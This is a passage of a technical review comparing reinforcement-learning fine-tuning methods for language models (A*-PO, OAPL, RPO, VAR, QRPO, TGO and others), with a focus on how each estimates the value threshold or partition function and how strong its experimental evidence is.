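The mean-reward method beats GRPO by 5.8 points on the smaller model and 11.8 on the larger. GSPO matches it on the larger model, so a KL penalty with a mean baseline is not the only way to get these scores. On the smaller model, an on-policy gradient also closes most of the gap, which suggests that the older data hurt GRPO's results and that Kimi's update tolerates such data. Reusing a large batch for 16 steps also cut total training time per token to less than a quarter of the on-policy run's.

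On the smaller model, the scores show no clear trend across the three values of β, and the score for the middle value is below the on-policy result. Each setting has one score, with no estimate of the variation between training runs, so differences of a point or two are weak evidence that one setting is better.

When Xu and colleagues replaced the mean with the estimated log Z, training became highly unstable and could collapse even with a much larger β. They attribute this to the sampling error above, but the level of the baseline may also matter. In a group with one correct response out of 16, the estimated log Z gives the correct response an initial weight of +1 and the 15 wrong ones a combined weight of −13, whereas the mean gives +1 and −1. Heavy negative weights can destabilise training on older data. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* finds that, without importance weights or a KL penalty,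 a baseline generally guarantees stability only if it is low enough to leave no negative weights. Xu and colleagues did not include a run with an accurate threshold, estimated from many more responses, which would have separated the effect of sampling error from that of the baseline's level.

### How far the theory explains the results

The theory assumes rewards of 0 and 1, but the experiments used −1 and +1. Only the gap between the two rewards relative to β matters, so the best run on the 30B model, at β = 0.1, corresponds to β = 0.05 in the examples above. The Kimi Team's rewards are harder to fit into the binary formulas, because *Kimi k1.5* also adds a bonus for short correct answers and a penalty for long responses.

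The gap between the ideal solution and a real round of training is larger. In the experiments, each response contributed to only one gradient step per round, which is far too little to fit a log ratio of 19. At β = 0.1, a log ratio of 1 changes a response's weight by only 0.1, while correct and wrong answers differ in reward by 2. For most of a round, the update is therefore close to an ordinary policy gradient with a mean baseline, and training does not reach the solution that the chi-squared penalty describes.

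Xu and colleagues checked one prediction during training. The largest drops in log probability over a round were smaller with the mean reward as the baseline than with the estimated log Z, and these drops grew as accuracy improved. Both patterns fit the Lambert W solution, but they also fit a simpler explanation, in which the push against a wrong response is proportional to how far its reward is below the baseline, and the mean reward rises with accuracy.

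The implementation also divides each response's squared error by its length, which the published formulas leave out. This would not change the ideal solution if the threshold were exact, because every residual is zero at that solution. The residuals cannot all be zero when the mean is used, so the weighting changes the solution and gives longer responses a stronger chi-squared penalty.

These results are evidence against estimating log Z from a few responses during training, but they do not show that an exact solution must be unstable. GVPO's loss has the exact optimum, and its weights differ from Kimi's only by the group's mean implicit reward, which is zero when a round begins. With small β and one pass over the data, the two updates should behave almost identically. Xu and colleagues did not compare them, so it is unknown whether the chi-squared penalty improves on a baseline that includes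 the implicit reward.

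## A*-PO and OAPL estimate the threshold from samples

Xu and colleagues' training runs became unstable when they estimated log Z from a few responses per problem. A*-PO, introduced by Brantley and colleagues in May 2025, also estimates the threshold from a few responses, but does so once, before training begins. The name comes from the optimal advantage, A*(x,y) = r(x,y) − V*(x). The method trained stably on mathematics problems with rewards of 0 and 1, although its thresholds were far below the values given by the theory.

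### Two stages

The first stage uses only the reference policy. For each training prompt, the reference writes N responses, a program checks the answers, and the method computes the sample estimate V̂(x) from the second section. With rewards of 0 and 1, this is the exact formula for binary rewards with p̂, the share of the N responses that are correct, in place of the true success rate:

V̂(x) = β log ( 1 + p̂ ( exp(1/β) − 1 ) )

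This stage computes no gradients, so it can run in parallel on software built for fast text generation.

In the second stage, the policy being trained generates one new response to each prompt and is updated with a few gradient steps on the squared residual, using the stored V̂(x) as a fixed threshold. A*-PO therefore does not need PPO's value network or the new group of responses that GRPO samples at every step. It also omits the clipping that both methods use.

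Rewards of 0 and 1 make the first stage practical. They have no long tail that sampling could miss, and the only unknown is how often a reward of 1 occurs, so estimating Z reduces to estimating a proportion.

Rare successes can still make the estimate inaccurate. If the reference solves a problem 5 per cent of the time, a sample of eight responses has a 66 per cent chance of containing no correct answer, in which case V̂ is 0. The true threshold is 0.14 at β = 1/2, so the error is modest, but at β = 0.001 it is 0.997, and the error is close to the largest possible.

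### The minimum success rate in the error bound

The derivative of V̂ with respect to p̂ gives the effect of a small error in the success rate:

dV̂/dp̂ = β / ( p̂ + 1/( exp(1/β) − 1 ) )

This slope is at most β times the smaller of exp(1/β) − 1 and 1/p̂. The leading β cancels when the loss divides the threshold by β. The other factor reappears in the guarantee that Brantley and colleagues prove. They assume that the reference solves every training problem with probability at least v, where v is greater than zero. They then bound how far the average reward over T rounds of training can fall short of the optimal policy's reward. Up to a constant, the bound has three terms. Two depend on the number of rounds, and the third comes from errors in the thresholds:

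( min{ exp(1/β) − 1, 1/v }² × D log(M/δ) / N )^(1/4)

M is the number of training prompts, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. D is the decoupling coefficient, which measures how hard it is to learn within the given set of policies.

At β = 1/2, exp(1/β) − 1 is 6.4, so the term stays finite even if the reference never solves some problems. At β = 0.001, exp(1/β) − 1 is about 10^434, and the bound is useful only because 1/v replaces it. Brantley and colleagues consider a positive v realistic because they do not expect reinforcement learning to solve problems that the reference fails in 50 attempts.

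Because of the fourth root, halving this term takes 16 times as many responses, so the guarantee is weak for small samples. With v = 0.05, a small β and N = 8, the term is about 2.7 before including the factors D and log(M/δ), which usually make it larger. The shortfall in reward cannot exceed 1, so the theorem does not justify using only eight responses, and the support for that choice comes from the experiments.

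### Results on mathematics problems

The main experiments used eight responses per prompt in the first stage. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B after training on 7,500 school competition problems from the MATH dataset. The times include A*-PO's first stage.

| Method | MATH500 | AMC 2023 | Training time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.8 | 39.6 | – | – |
| PPO | 74.4 | 55.5 | 20.5 hours | 93% |
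| GRPO | 73.2 | 55.9 | 20.2 hours | 78% |
| REBEL | 74.6 | 56.9 | 14.7 hours | 99% |
| A*-PO | 76.2 | 56.3 | 11.0 hours | 77% |

A*-PO's saving in time is clearer than its gain in accuracy. MATH500 has 500 problems, so a score near 75 has a standard error of about 1.9 points from the choice of problems alone. With smaller models, A*-PO and GRPO scored almost the same, at 57.8 and 58.0 respectively with 1.5 billion parameters, and 66.2 and 66.0 with 3 billion. GRPO also used only two responses per prompt, compared with 16 in GFlowRL's experiments. A larger group would have made GRPO even slower, but might have made it more accurate.

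A*-PO's policy also stayed closest to the reference. Brantley and colleagues attribute this to the penalty for moving away from it, but GRPO made twice as many updates, which could also explain why its policy moved further.

A*-PO also trained faster when responses were longer. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with a context of 16,384 tokens. Average accuracy on four sets of competition problems was 21.6 per cent for A*-PO, 21.5 for PPO and 21.0 for GRPO. Training took 49 hours with A*-PO, 88 with PPO and 90 with GRPO.

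Another test excluded every problem that the reference model failed in all eight attempts. This cut the second stage's training time by 28 per cent, and accuracy on MATH500 was slightly higher than without the filter. Such problems have V̂ = 0, so a further wrong answer has a residual near zero and barely changes the model.

### Two values of β

The derivation and the error bound use the same β in both stages, but the experiments used β₁ = 1/2 to estimate the threshold and β₂ = 0.001 to train the policy. Brantley and colleagues explain that the larger value gives a smoother estimate, while the smaller one lets the policy move further from the reference to increase reward.

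The difference is large. For a problem that the reference solves 25 per cent of the time, training at β₂ = 0.001 has these targets:

| | Threshold from β₁ = 1/2 | Threshold from β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.48 | 0.999 |
| Target log ratio of a correct response | 523 | 1.39 |
| Target log ratio of a wrong response | −477 | −999 |

No policy can meet the targets in the middle column, because correct responses together can become at most four times as likely, a log ratio of 1.39. Brantley and colleagues motivate the loss by noting that the optimal policy makes every residual zero. With their settings, however, the optimal policy for β = 0.001 would leave a residual of 0.52 on every response to this problem, so A*-PO as they ran it does not fit the optimal advantage in the sense its name suggests.

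Training can still head towards the optimal policy for β₂, because the second stage uses new responses from the current policy. For such responses, an error in the threshold drops out of the expected gradient, as the second section showed. A second theorem in the A*-PO paper is consistent with this. It bounds the error of gradient descent on new responses for log-linear policies, in which each response's score is a weighted sum of fixed features, and the bound contains neither N nor the minimum success rate. The implementation comes close to using only new responses, since it splits each batch into two gradient steps and only the second uses slightly outdated ones.

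In practice, A*-PO is close to an ordinary policy gradient with a separate fixed baseline for each prompt. Its target is the optimal policy for β = 0.001, which would solve almost every training problem that the reference can solve at all. The trained models fell well short of this, with accuracy between the reference's pass@4 and pass@8 (the chances that at least one of four or eight attempts is correct).

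The mean square of r − V̂ roughly measures the noise that such a baseline leaves. At the start of training on the 25 per cent problem, it is 0.24 with a threshold of 0.48 and 0.75 with a threshold of 0.999. With the higher threshold, a correct response would get a weight of 0.001 and a wrong one −0.999, so the model would learn almost entirely from wrong responses.

The same measure may explain why eight responses are enough. Brantley and colleagues varied N from 1 to 32 on a 3-billion-parameter model and found that accuracy on MATH500 rose with N and levelled off near 8. At β₁ = 1/2, the mean square in the example is 0.375 with one response, 0.265 with eight and 0.239 with unlimited responses. Going from one response to eight thus removes about four-fifths of the noise that estimating the threshold adds. The researchers instead argue that V̂ should at least match the reference's pass@4,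 and that eight responses estimate it well enough for that.

They also varied β₁ from infinity, where V̂ is the mean reward, down to 1/8. For the 25 per cent problem, these extremes give thresholds of 0.25 and 0.83. Training reward and MATH500 accuracy both improved as β₁ fell. Brantley and colleagues warn that a lower β₁ could set a threshold the model cannot realistically reach. They did not test β₁ = 0.001, which would match the training stage.

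This trend probably occurs because the model improves while V̂ stays fixed, so a baseline equal to the reference's success rate soon becomes too low. The most useful V̂ may be close to the accuracy the model reaches during training, which can be far below V*(x) at β₂. Noise at the start of training cannot explain the trend, because the mean reward would then be the best of these baselines.

### OAPL takes a lagged copy as its reference

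Large training systems often use one program to generate responses and another to compute gradients. The two can assign different probabilities to the same text even when they run the same model, and the generator often runs an older copy. The usual correction is importance weighting, which adds noise. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026) introduces Optimal Advantage-based Policy Optimization with Lagged Inference policy (OAPL), which instead uses the generator's policy, π_g, as the reference in the KL penalty.

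The generator samples a group of G responses to each prompt, and OAPL applies A*-PO's formula to their rewards to get V̂(x). The trainer then minimises the squared residual over the same responses, with the generator's policy π_g in place of π_ref. After L training steps, the system copies the trainer's current model to the generator and discards the old responses, so every estimate uses responses from a single policy. Only the limited change in each round constrains how far the policy moves from the original model.

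Unlike A*-PO, OAPL trains off-policy, so an error in V̂ changes the solution. The experiments again used two values of β, with β₁ = 1 for the threshold and β₂ = 0.001 for training, and G = 8. Ritter and colleagues also tried β₁ = 5 and β₂ = 0.01 on mathematics, but never set β₁ equal to β₂. The table shows a group with one correct response out of eight. Each weight is the reward minus the baseline, which equals the residual at the start of a round.

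| Baseline | Value | Weight of the correct response | Combined weight of seven wrong responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.125 | +0.88 | −0.88 |
| V̂ at β₁ = 1 | 0.195 | +0.81 | −1.36 |
| V̂ at β₁ = 0.001 | 0.998 | +0.002 | −6.99 |

OAPL's baseline is close to the mean reward that Kimi's method subtracts, and far from the estimate OAPL would get by using its training β. This may be why OAPL trained stably while Xu and colleagues' runs with an estimated log Z did not. Their estimate used the small training β and gave wrong responses heavy negative weights.

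The penalty for diverging from π_g is weak at β₂ = 0.001, but it is more noticeable for long responses. If the log probability of each token in a 10,000-token response rises by 0.01 on average, the implicit reward is 0.1.

### OAPL's results

Ritter and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 on mathematics three times with OAPL and three times with GRPO. OAPL updated its generator every 50 steps. GRPO's generator was at most one step behind, and importance weights corrected for the difference. OAPL had higher average accuracy on the 2025 AIME, HMMT and BRUMO competitions, whether the model had one, five or ten attempts at each problem. Its responses also stayed varied, while GRPO's became much more uniform. OAPL's training remained stable when the researchers updated the generator only every 100 steps. The benchmark scores use the highest accuracy that each run reached, so both methods'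 scores are somewhat higher than they would be if the checkpoints had been chosen on separate problems.

The coding experiment used much older data. The researchers started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the base model of DeepCoder, a public coding model trained with a modified GRPO. They generated eight responses to each of DeepCoder's training prompts, removed the prompts with no correct response, and trained for one pass of about 400 gradient steps without refreshing the data. They then used the resulting model to generate new responses to 4,000 of the prompts and trained on these for four more passes.

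The final model matched or slightly exceeded DeepCoder on 279 LiveCodeBench problems, using about 200,000 training responses compared with about 650,000 for DeepCoder. Part of DeepCoder's training used shorter responses, and counting each of those as half a response lowers its total to about 580,000. Ritter and colleagues reported the best of four checkpoints. They could not reproduce DeepCoder's published score of 60.6 per cent, so the comparison uses the lower score from their own evaluation.

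These experiments support training on responses hundreds of steps old, but they do not isolate the effect of the estimated threshold, because no run tested OAPL with the group's mean reward as its baseline. With β₁ = 1, the two baselines are so close that the difference might be hard to detect.

### Reward partitioning adds up the stored responses

A*-PO and OAPL generate responses for their estimates. Reward Partitioning Optimization (RPO) instead works with a stored dataset that contains several scored responses to each prompt. Faye, Azzag and Lebbah (2025), in *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning*, keep DRO's squared loss but replace its value network with β log Ẑ(x), where

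Ẑ(x) = Σ_j π_ref(y_j|x) exp(r(x,y_j)/β)

The sum runs over the four stored responses to prompt x. Each term is correct, but the full sum has a term for every possible response, and these four usually make up a negligible part of it. The estimate is therefore far too low.

Suppose β = 1 and a prompt has two stored responses. The first has a reference log probability of −100 and a reward of 0, and the second has a reference log probability of −120 and a reward of 2. Then log Ẑ is about −100, although the true threshold cannot be below the mean reward. The target log ratios are about 100 and 102, so both responses should become far more likely than under the reference policy. The first response has a target probability of almost 1 and the second about e^(−18), although the second has the higher reward. In general, the target probabilities of the stored responses sum to exactly 1, which leaves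 no probability for any other response.

A sampling estimate would have to drop the factor π_ref if the responses came from the reference policy. If they came from other models, it would have to divide π_ref by the probability those models assigned to each response, which datasets rarely record.

Faye and colleagues nevertheless report strong results. They trained six models on UltraFeedback, which has four responses per prompt. With Mistral-7B, GPT-4o chose RPO's answers over DRO's for 88.9 per cent of held-out UltraFeedback prompts. The figure was much lower on AlpacaEval (57.4 per cent) and GSM8K (52.4 per cent). All methods used β = 1 and the same learning rate, so the researchers did not tune these settings separately for DRO.

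Their ablations are hard to reconcile with the printed formula. Removing the estimated threshold should lower the target log ratios in the example from about 100 to 0 and 2, but Mistral-7B's win rate against SFT fell only from 88.6 to 86.7 per cent. When they kept a quarter of the responses, which leaves one per prompt, the win rate was still 85.1 per cent. With one response, Ẑ contains only that response's term, so the response's target probability is 1 whatever its reward, and the rewards do not affect the loss. The code may average log probabilities over tokens, which would make the threshold term much smaller, but the published algorithm does not include this step.

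### Variational alignment estimates Z within a batch

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF in an SFT Way*, use Z(x) in a different loss. Their method, variational alignment with re-weighting (VAR), minimises KL(π*‖π_θ). This is the same as maximising the average of log π_θ over responses from π*. Rewriting it as an average over the reference policy gives

E_{y∼π_ref} [ ( exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x) ) log π_θ(y|x) ]

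This is supervised fine-tuning with each response weighted by exp((r − V*(x))/β), which is above 1 exactly when the reward is above the threshold. The weight is always positive, so a response loses probability only because others gain more. Du and colleagues chose this form to avoid the instability that negative weights can cause.

An error in Z(x) does less harm here than in a squared loss. An error that scales every weight for a prompt by the same factor changes only the prompt's influence on the shared parameters, not the best distribution for that prompt. This holds only if all responses to the prompt use the same estimate.

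VAR's estimate comes from a batch of B prompts, each with one response:

Ẑ(x_i) = (1/B) Σ_j π_ref(y_j|x_i) exp(r(x_i,y_j)/β)

Du and colleagues describe the responses as samples from the reference policy. In that case the average should not include the factor π_ref, because likely responses already appear more often in the sample. With the factor, the average tends to Σ_y π_ref(y|x)² exp(r(x,y)/β) instead of Z(x). The factor would be right, up to a constant, if the responses were drawn uniformly from all possible text, and they do assume a uniform distribution. But y_i is the only response in the batch that answers the prompt x_i.

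This has a serious consequence. Suppose the reference gives y_i a log probability of −100, and gives each unrelated response −200 after the same prompt. The term for y_i then dominates the sum unless the unrelated responses have rewards higher by about 100β, so

Ẑ(x_i) ≈ (1/B) π_ref(y_i|x_i) exp(r(x_i,y_i)/β)

Dividing exp(r(x_i,y_i)/β) by this estimate leaves a weight of about B/π_ref(y_i|x_i). The reward cancels, and the least likely responses get the largest weights. The printed algorithm therefore does not approximate the optimal policy for long responses. Averaging the log probabilities over tokens would make the weights depend on the rewards again, but Ẑ would still not be an estimate of Z(x).

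VAR usually scored higher than DPO. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained on UltraFeedback, VAR averaged 68.4 over four tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and reasoning, compared with 57.4 for DPO and 61.8 before training. In a test of helpfulness and harmlessness with Qwen2.5-3B, VAR's average reward was 67.3, close to GRPO's 68.2, and an epoch of training took 42 minutes, compared with almost three hours for GRPO. The same reward model supplied the training rewards and the scores in this second test.

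The UltraFeedback experiment trained VAR on the highest-rated response to each prompt, but the results do not include ordinary fine-tuning on the same responses. The gain over DPO could therefore come from imitating good answers, regardless of how VAR weights them.

Du and colleagues also compared batch sizes of 2, 4 and 8, which gave averages of 67.5, 68.3 and 68.4. Estimating Z(x) from eight reference responses to each prompt gave 68.3. They conclude that the batch estimate, which takes less compute, is good enough. But with one training response per prompt, Z(x) affects only each prompt's weight, so the scores would also be similar if its value hardly mattered.

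## QRPO changes the reward so that the threshold is known

A*-PO and OAPL have to estimate a threshold for each prompt because the distribution of rewards is unknown and differs between prompts. Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), which Matrenok and colleagues introduced in July 2025 and presented at NeurIPS that year, replaces each reward with a rank. For continuous rewards, the ranks have the same distribution on every prompt, so the partition function has a simple formula and one threshold is exact for all prompts.

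### The quantile reward and its partition function

The new reward is the response's quantile, the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that score no higher:

r_q(x,y) = P_{y′∼π_ref} ( r(x,y′) ≤ r(x,y) )

If the original rewards are continuous, so that ties have probability zero, a random reference response has a 30 per cent chance of ranking in the bottom 30 per cent, and the same holds for any other share u. The quantiles of reference responses are therefore uniform between 0 and 1. Since Z depends only on the distribution of rewards under the reference policy, two lines are enough:

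P( r_q ≤ u ) = u for 0 ≤ u ≤ 1

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(u/β) du = β ( exp(1/β) − 1 )

Neither line depends on the prompt. The threshold is β log Z, which is very close to 1 + β log β when β is 0.1 or less. Because the reward is now a percentile rank, so is the threshold:

| β | Threshold | Reference responses above it | Factor on the best response | Factor on the median response | KL divergence of the optimum |
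|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.541 | 46% | 1.6 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.770 | 23% | 10 | 0.07 | 1.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.954 | 4.6% | 100 | 2 × 10^(−20) | 3.6 |
| 0.001 | 0.993 | 0.7% | 1,000 | below 10^(−200) | 5.9 |

With a weaker KL penalty, fewer responses exceed the threshold. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy makes a response more likely than the reference does only if its reward is above the 77th percentile of rewards for the reference's responses. At β = 0.01, the threshold rises to the 95th percentile.

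When β is small, QRPO's optimal policy can make a response at most about 1/β times as likely as it is under the reference. Best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the reference and keeps the best, can make a response at most N times as likely. Matrenok and colleagues accordingly interpret QRPO's optimal policy as an approximation to best-of-N with N = 1/β + 1.

A known threshold also lets us predict which responses should become less likely, which DPO's loss does not allow. In one preference dataset, the preferred responses had an average quantile of about 0.91 and the others about 0.45. With β = 0.1, the preferred responses became more likely after an initial dip, and the others became less likely. With β between 0.0001 and 0.01, both became less likely. Both results fit the thresholds in the table. When the researchers trained on the reference model's own responses, the average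 probability fell at every β they tried, up to 0.1, as expected when most responses are below the threshold.

### The algorithm

Before training, the reference model writes n responses to each prompt, and a reward model or program scores them. The method also needs the reward and the reference log probability of each training response. It then estimates the response's quantile by counting:

r̂_q(x,y) = (1/n) Σ_j 1{ r(x,y_j) ≤ r(x,y) }

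where the indicator 1{·} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Training minimises the squared residual

( r̂_q(x,y) − 1 − β log β − β log ( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) )²

Each response therefore has a fixed target for its log ratio, and the loss does not require a second training response. The reference samples can also serve as training responses. Matrenok and colleagues used between 1 and 20 reference samples per prompt. They sampled from the model's unmodified distribution (temperature 1) because lower temperatures had given less varied rewards and worse results in early tests.

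### Error from a small reference sample

The formula for Z removes the sampling error from the threshold but introduces a smaller one into the reward. The estimated quantile has a standard deviation of

√( r_q (1 − r_q) / n )

With ten samples, the standard error of the estimated quantile is at most 0.16, whatever the original rewards look like. As the second section showed, estimating the threshold directly for normal rewards at β = 0.1 would take more samples than anyone could draw. The estimated quantile is also right on average, unlike an estimate of log Z from samples.

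The loss still divides the error by β, so an error of 0.16 changes the target log ratio by 1.6 at β = 0.1 and by 16 at β = 0.01. A small sample also gives coarse ranks. With 20 samples, the possible estimates near the top are 0.90, 0.95 and 1, so at β = 0.01 only a response that scores at least as high as all 20 gets an estimate above the threshold of 0.954. With one sample, the estimate is 0 or 1, depending only on whether the response matched or beat one random alternative.

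The experiments suggest that the number of reference samples matters mainly when the training responses resemble the reference model's. For Llama models trained on their own earlier responses, the reward rose steadily as Matrenok and colleagues added reference samples. When the training responses came from a stronger model, one to three samples were nearly as good as many, because most of those responses scored higher than almost all of the reference model's responses and further samples barely changed their ranks.

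### Rewards with ties

The quantiles are uniformly distributed only when there are few ties, which rules out rewards that can only be 0 or 1. Suppose the reference solves a problem 5 per cent of the time. The failures all tie, so each has a quantile of 0.95, and each success has a quantile of 1. At β = 0.05 the continuous formula gives a threshold of 0.85, which is below both quantiles, so training would push up the probability of every response, including the failures.

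For rewards with fewer than about ten possible values, Matrenok and colleagues instead estimate how often each value occurs and add up the terms:

Z(x) ≈ Σ_i P̂(r_i|x) exp( F̂(r_i|x)/β )

where P̂ is the estimated frequency of reward r_i and F̂ is the estimated share of responses that score no higher. In the example this gives a threshold of 0.954, which lies between the two quantiles. But the threshold again differs between prompts and needs sampling.

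Even with the correct Z, quantiles weaken the incentive on hard problems. With binary rewards, the gap between the quantiles of a success and a failure equals the reference's success rate, which is 0.05 here. The optimal policy for the quantile reward solves the problem 12.5 per cent of the time, while the one for the original reward at the same β would solve it almost always. On a problem that the reference solves 95 per cent of the time, the gap is 0.95. Matrenok and colleagues derived the version for discrete rewards but left testing it to future work.

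### Other reward shapes

A further function f can reshape the quantile, and for continuous rewards Z remains a one-dimensional integral that a computer can evaluate once for each β:

Z = ∫₀¹ exp( f(t)/β ) dt

| Reward after the transformation | Partition function |
|---|---|
| r_q | β ( exp(1/β) − 1 ) |
| log r_q | β / (β + 1) |
| √r_q | 2β ( β + (1 − β) exp(1/β) ) |
| Normal score with the same quantile | exp( 1/(2β²) ) |

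The logarithm produces best-of-N exactly, with N = 1/β + 1, though it slightly lowered performance in preliminary experiments. The function in the last row makes the rewards for every prompt follow a standard normal distribution. At β = 0.1 its threshold is 5, as in the normal example in the second section, and finding it requires no sampling. However, estimating a response's quantile precisely enough to tell whether the response is above that threshold would take millions of reference samples.

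For small β, the choice of f often makes little difference. Matrenok and colleagues prove that all smooth, increasing functions with a finite value and a non-zero slope at t = 1 lead to nearly the same optimal policy if one rescales β by that slope. This policy then puts almost all its probability on the top quantiles, where any such function is close to a straight line. The normal score has no finite value at t = 1, so the theorem does not cover it.

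### What the quantile discards

QRPO's formula is exact for the quantile reward, which generally has a different optimal policy from the original reward. In the three-response example from the first section, A, B and C have quantiles of 0.5, 0.8 and 1. These would stay the same if C's reward were 200 instead of 2, or only slightly above B's.

With continuous rewards, the same loss of scale compresses large differences between the highest rewards. The table compares two optimal policies for a prompt with normally distributed rewards. Both have a KL divergence of 1.3 from the reference, which requires β = 0.1 with the quantile reward and β = 0.62 with the original reward measured in standard deviations.

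| Response's original reward | Factor with the quantile reward | Factor with the original reward |
|---|---|---|
| At the mean | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| 2 standard deviations above | 8.0 | 6.9 |
| 4 standard deviations above | 10.0 | 173 |

The quantile reward compresses the extreme score, which limits the damage if the score is a mistake by the reward model but removes most of the reason to prefer the answer if it is outstanding.

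QRPO also removes differences between prompts in how widely rewards are spread. On one prompt the best answer may be far better than the rest, while on another all the answers may be about equally good and differ in reward only because of noise in the reward model. QRPO sets the same targets for both prompts, whereas the original objective would barely change the policy on the second.

Matrenok and colleagues consider this normalisation useful because it makes β independent of the reward's original scale, so developers can compare values of β across tasks. They acknowledge that the new distribution may not suit every task and propose reshaping it with the function f. But a single f gives every prompt the same distribution, so it cannot restore the information about which prompts had large differences.

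The quantiles also become less informative as the policy improves, because most of its responses eventually outrank nearly all of the original reference's. Matrenok and colleagues suggest updating the reference between rounds. With a fixed reward, two rounds at β = 0.1 would be equivalent to one at β = 0.05, as the second section showed. But recomputing the quantiles against each new reference changes the reward, so two such rounds can make the best response up to 100 times as likely, compared with 20 times for one round at β = 0.05. A single round would need β = 0.01 to have the same limit of 100.

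### The chat experiments

Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO, REBEL and SimPO, a variant of DPO that replaces the implicit reward with the average log probability per token and has no reference model. They trained 225 models with each method. Most were chat models, trained from two starting models (Llama 8B Tülu 3 SFT and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2) on two datasets, with six ways of preparing the data and nine combinations of learning rate and β. The rewards came from the reward model ArmoRM. They chose each method's best model on a validation set and tested it on separate prompts.

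The table shows win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, after its correction for length:

| Starting model and dataset | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Magpie-Air | 47.7 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 39.4 | 47.0 | 39.5 | 49.8 |
| Mistral, Magpie-Air | 42.1 | 44.0 | 40.7 | 44.4 |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 38.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 |

QRPO had or tied for the highest score in every row, but its lead over SimPO was small except on UltraFeedback with Llama. Without the length correction, DPO beat QRPO in both Mistral rows. The researchers trained each configuration only once, so their error bars don't include the variation between training runs.

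The best settings were far from those where an exact threshold should matter most. All four of QRPO's best chat models used β of 0.003 or less. The best Llama model on Magpie-Air used β = 0.0003 and a single reference sample per prompt, so each estimated quantile was 0 or 1 and the threshold was 0.998. At the start of training, a response's weight was +0.002 if it beat its reference sample and −0.998 if it lost. The model therefore learned almost entirely from losing responses, which it was trained to make less likely.

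Matrenok and colleagues say this regime relies on the network to generalise in the right direction, since the loss does not control where the lost probability goes. In their experiments, performance improved rapidly and then deteriorated sharply, and the best Llama checkpoint on Magpie-Air came about a fifth of the way through training. For large training pipelines, they recommend a higher β and several rounds with fresh responses.

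The comparison also does not show why QRPO did well. REBEL used the original rewards, so the two methods differed both in the reward and in how they handled the threshold. The researchers did not test REBEL with the quantile rewards or QRPO with a deliberately wrong threshold. They excluded DRO because it trains two models jointly and had no public implementation. Although QRPO can learn from one response per prompt, they trained it on both responses from each pair to match the other methods' data.

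### Code and length bias

The code experiment used about 2,600 LeetCode problems. After extra SFT on correct solutions, the Llama model wrote 20 programs for each problem. The reward was the share of test cases a program passed, and Matrenok and colleagues treated it as continuous.

| Method | Average share of test cases passed |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.9% ± 0.5 |
| SFT on correct solutions | 18.8% ± 1.1 |
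| SimPO | 22.3% ± 1.4 |
| REBEL | 26.1% ± 1.8 |
| DPO | 30.2% ± 1.4 |
| QRPO | 32.7% ± 1.0 |

Matrenok and colleagues attribute QRPO's lead to its use of the reward's value, which the other methods lose by converting it to preferences. This does not explain why REBEL, which uses numerical reward differences, did worse than DPO. The lead over DPO is also uncertain, because the test set had only about 110 problems, and on a validation set of the same size DPO scored 31.7 per cent and QRPO 31.6.

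The evidence on length bias favours numerical rewards more clearly. For each trained chat model, the researchers compared the implicit rewards of its responses with their lengths relative to the reference model's responses to the same prompts. With DPO and SimPO, longer responses tended to have higher implicit rewards, even though SimPO's responses were shorter on average than DPO's. QRPO and REBEL showed this pattern much less. ArmoRM's developers had adjusted its scores to reduce length bias, and the researchers suggest that keeping only the label for the better response loses some of that correction. The known threshold does not explain the difference, since REBEL also showed less length bias.

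A weak link between length and implicit reward does not guarantee short answers. The AlpacaEval win rate of QRPO's Llama model trained on UltraFeedback fell from 65.6 per cent to 49.8 per cent after the length correction. This drop suggests that its answers were much longer than GPT-4 Turbo's.

### Later use

The largest reported test of QRPO is in *Apertus* (September 2025), which describes a family of open models from the Swiss AI Initiative. The initiative had also supported the QRPO research. The models' developers found that QRPO and DPO performed similarly at 8 billion parameters and that QRPO did better at 70 billion. They used QRPO with a reward model and with another language model's judgements of how well responses followed a set of values. These judgements suit QRPO because a quantile requires only a ranking.

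The developers adopted a length-normalised version of the loss. If that loss divides the log ratio by the number of tokens, as FlowRL does, the formula for Z no longer gives the exact threshold.

Other researchers have continued to look for exact targets for single responses. In *Reward Alignment Optimization* (ACL 2026), Li, Leng and colleagues use an explicit reward model to set each response's target probability, and they handle the normalising terms with a principle they call prefix consistency.

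The successor to Apertus returned to comparisons. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), its developers used DPO for qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness, then a self-distillation method to align the models with a written charter. Online DPO alone made the 70-billion-parameter model's responses short and brittle, so the developers trained it on stored pairs first. The change of method between the two generations is not a direct test of DPO against QRPO.

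## Threshold-guided optimisation uses one cut-off for the whole dataset

QRPO ranks each response against the reference policy's other responses to the same prompt, so it needs extra samples for every prompt. Threshold-Guided Optimization (TGO), which Bai and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, ranks each response against all the scores in the dataset, regardless of prompt. It therefore needs only one scored output per prompt. Bai and colleagues developed TGO for image and video generators, where people often rate outputs one at a time, but its loss also works for language models.

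### The method

TGO makes two substitutions in the exact rule. An observed score s, from a person or a reward model, stands in for the reward, and a single number τ stands in for V*(x) on every prompt. This number is a percentile p of all the scores, by default the median. A sample gets the label l = 1 if s ≥ τ and l = 0 otherwise. With r̂ for the implicit reward, the loss is

L_TGO(θ) = −E [ w ( l log σ( r̂(x,y) ) + (1 − l) log( 1 − σ( r̂(x,y) ) ) ) ], where w = 1 + c |s − τ|

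The weight w gives more influence to scores far from the cut-off, which Bai and colleagues consider less ambiguous. They use c = 5 by default. With c = 0, the loss is BCO's cross-entropy with the reference point δ fixed at 0, so TGO adds the weight and the source of the labels.

### Two prompts whose scores do not overlap

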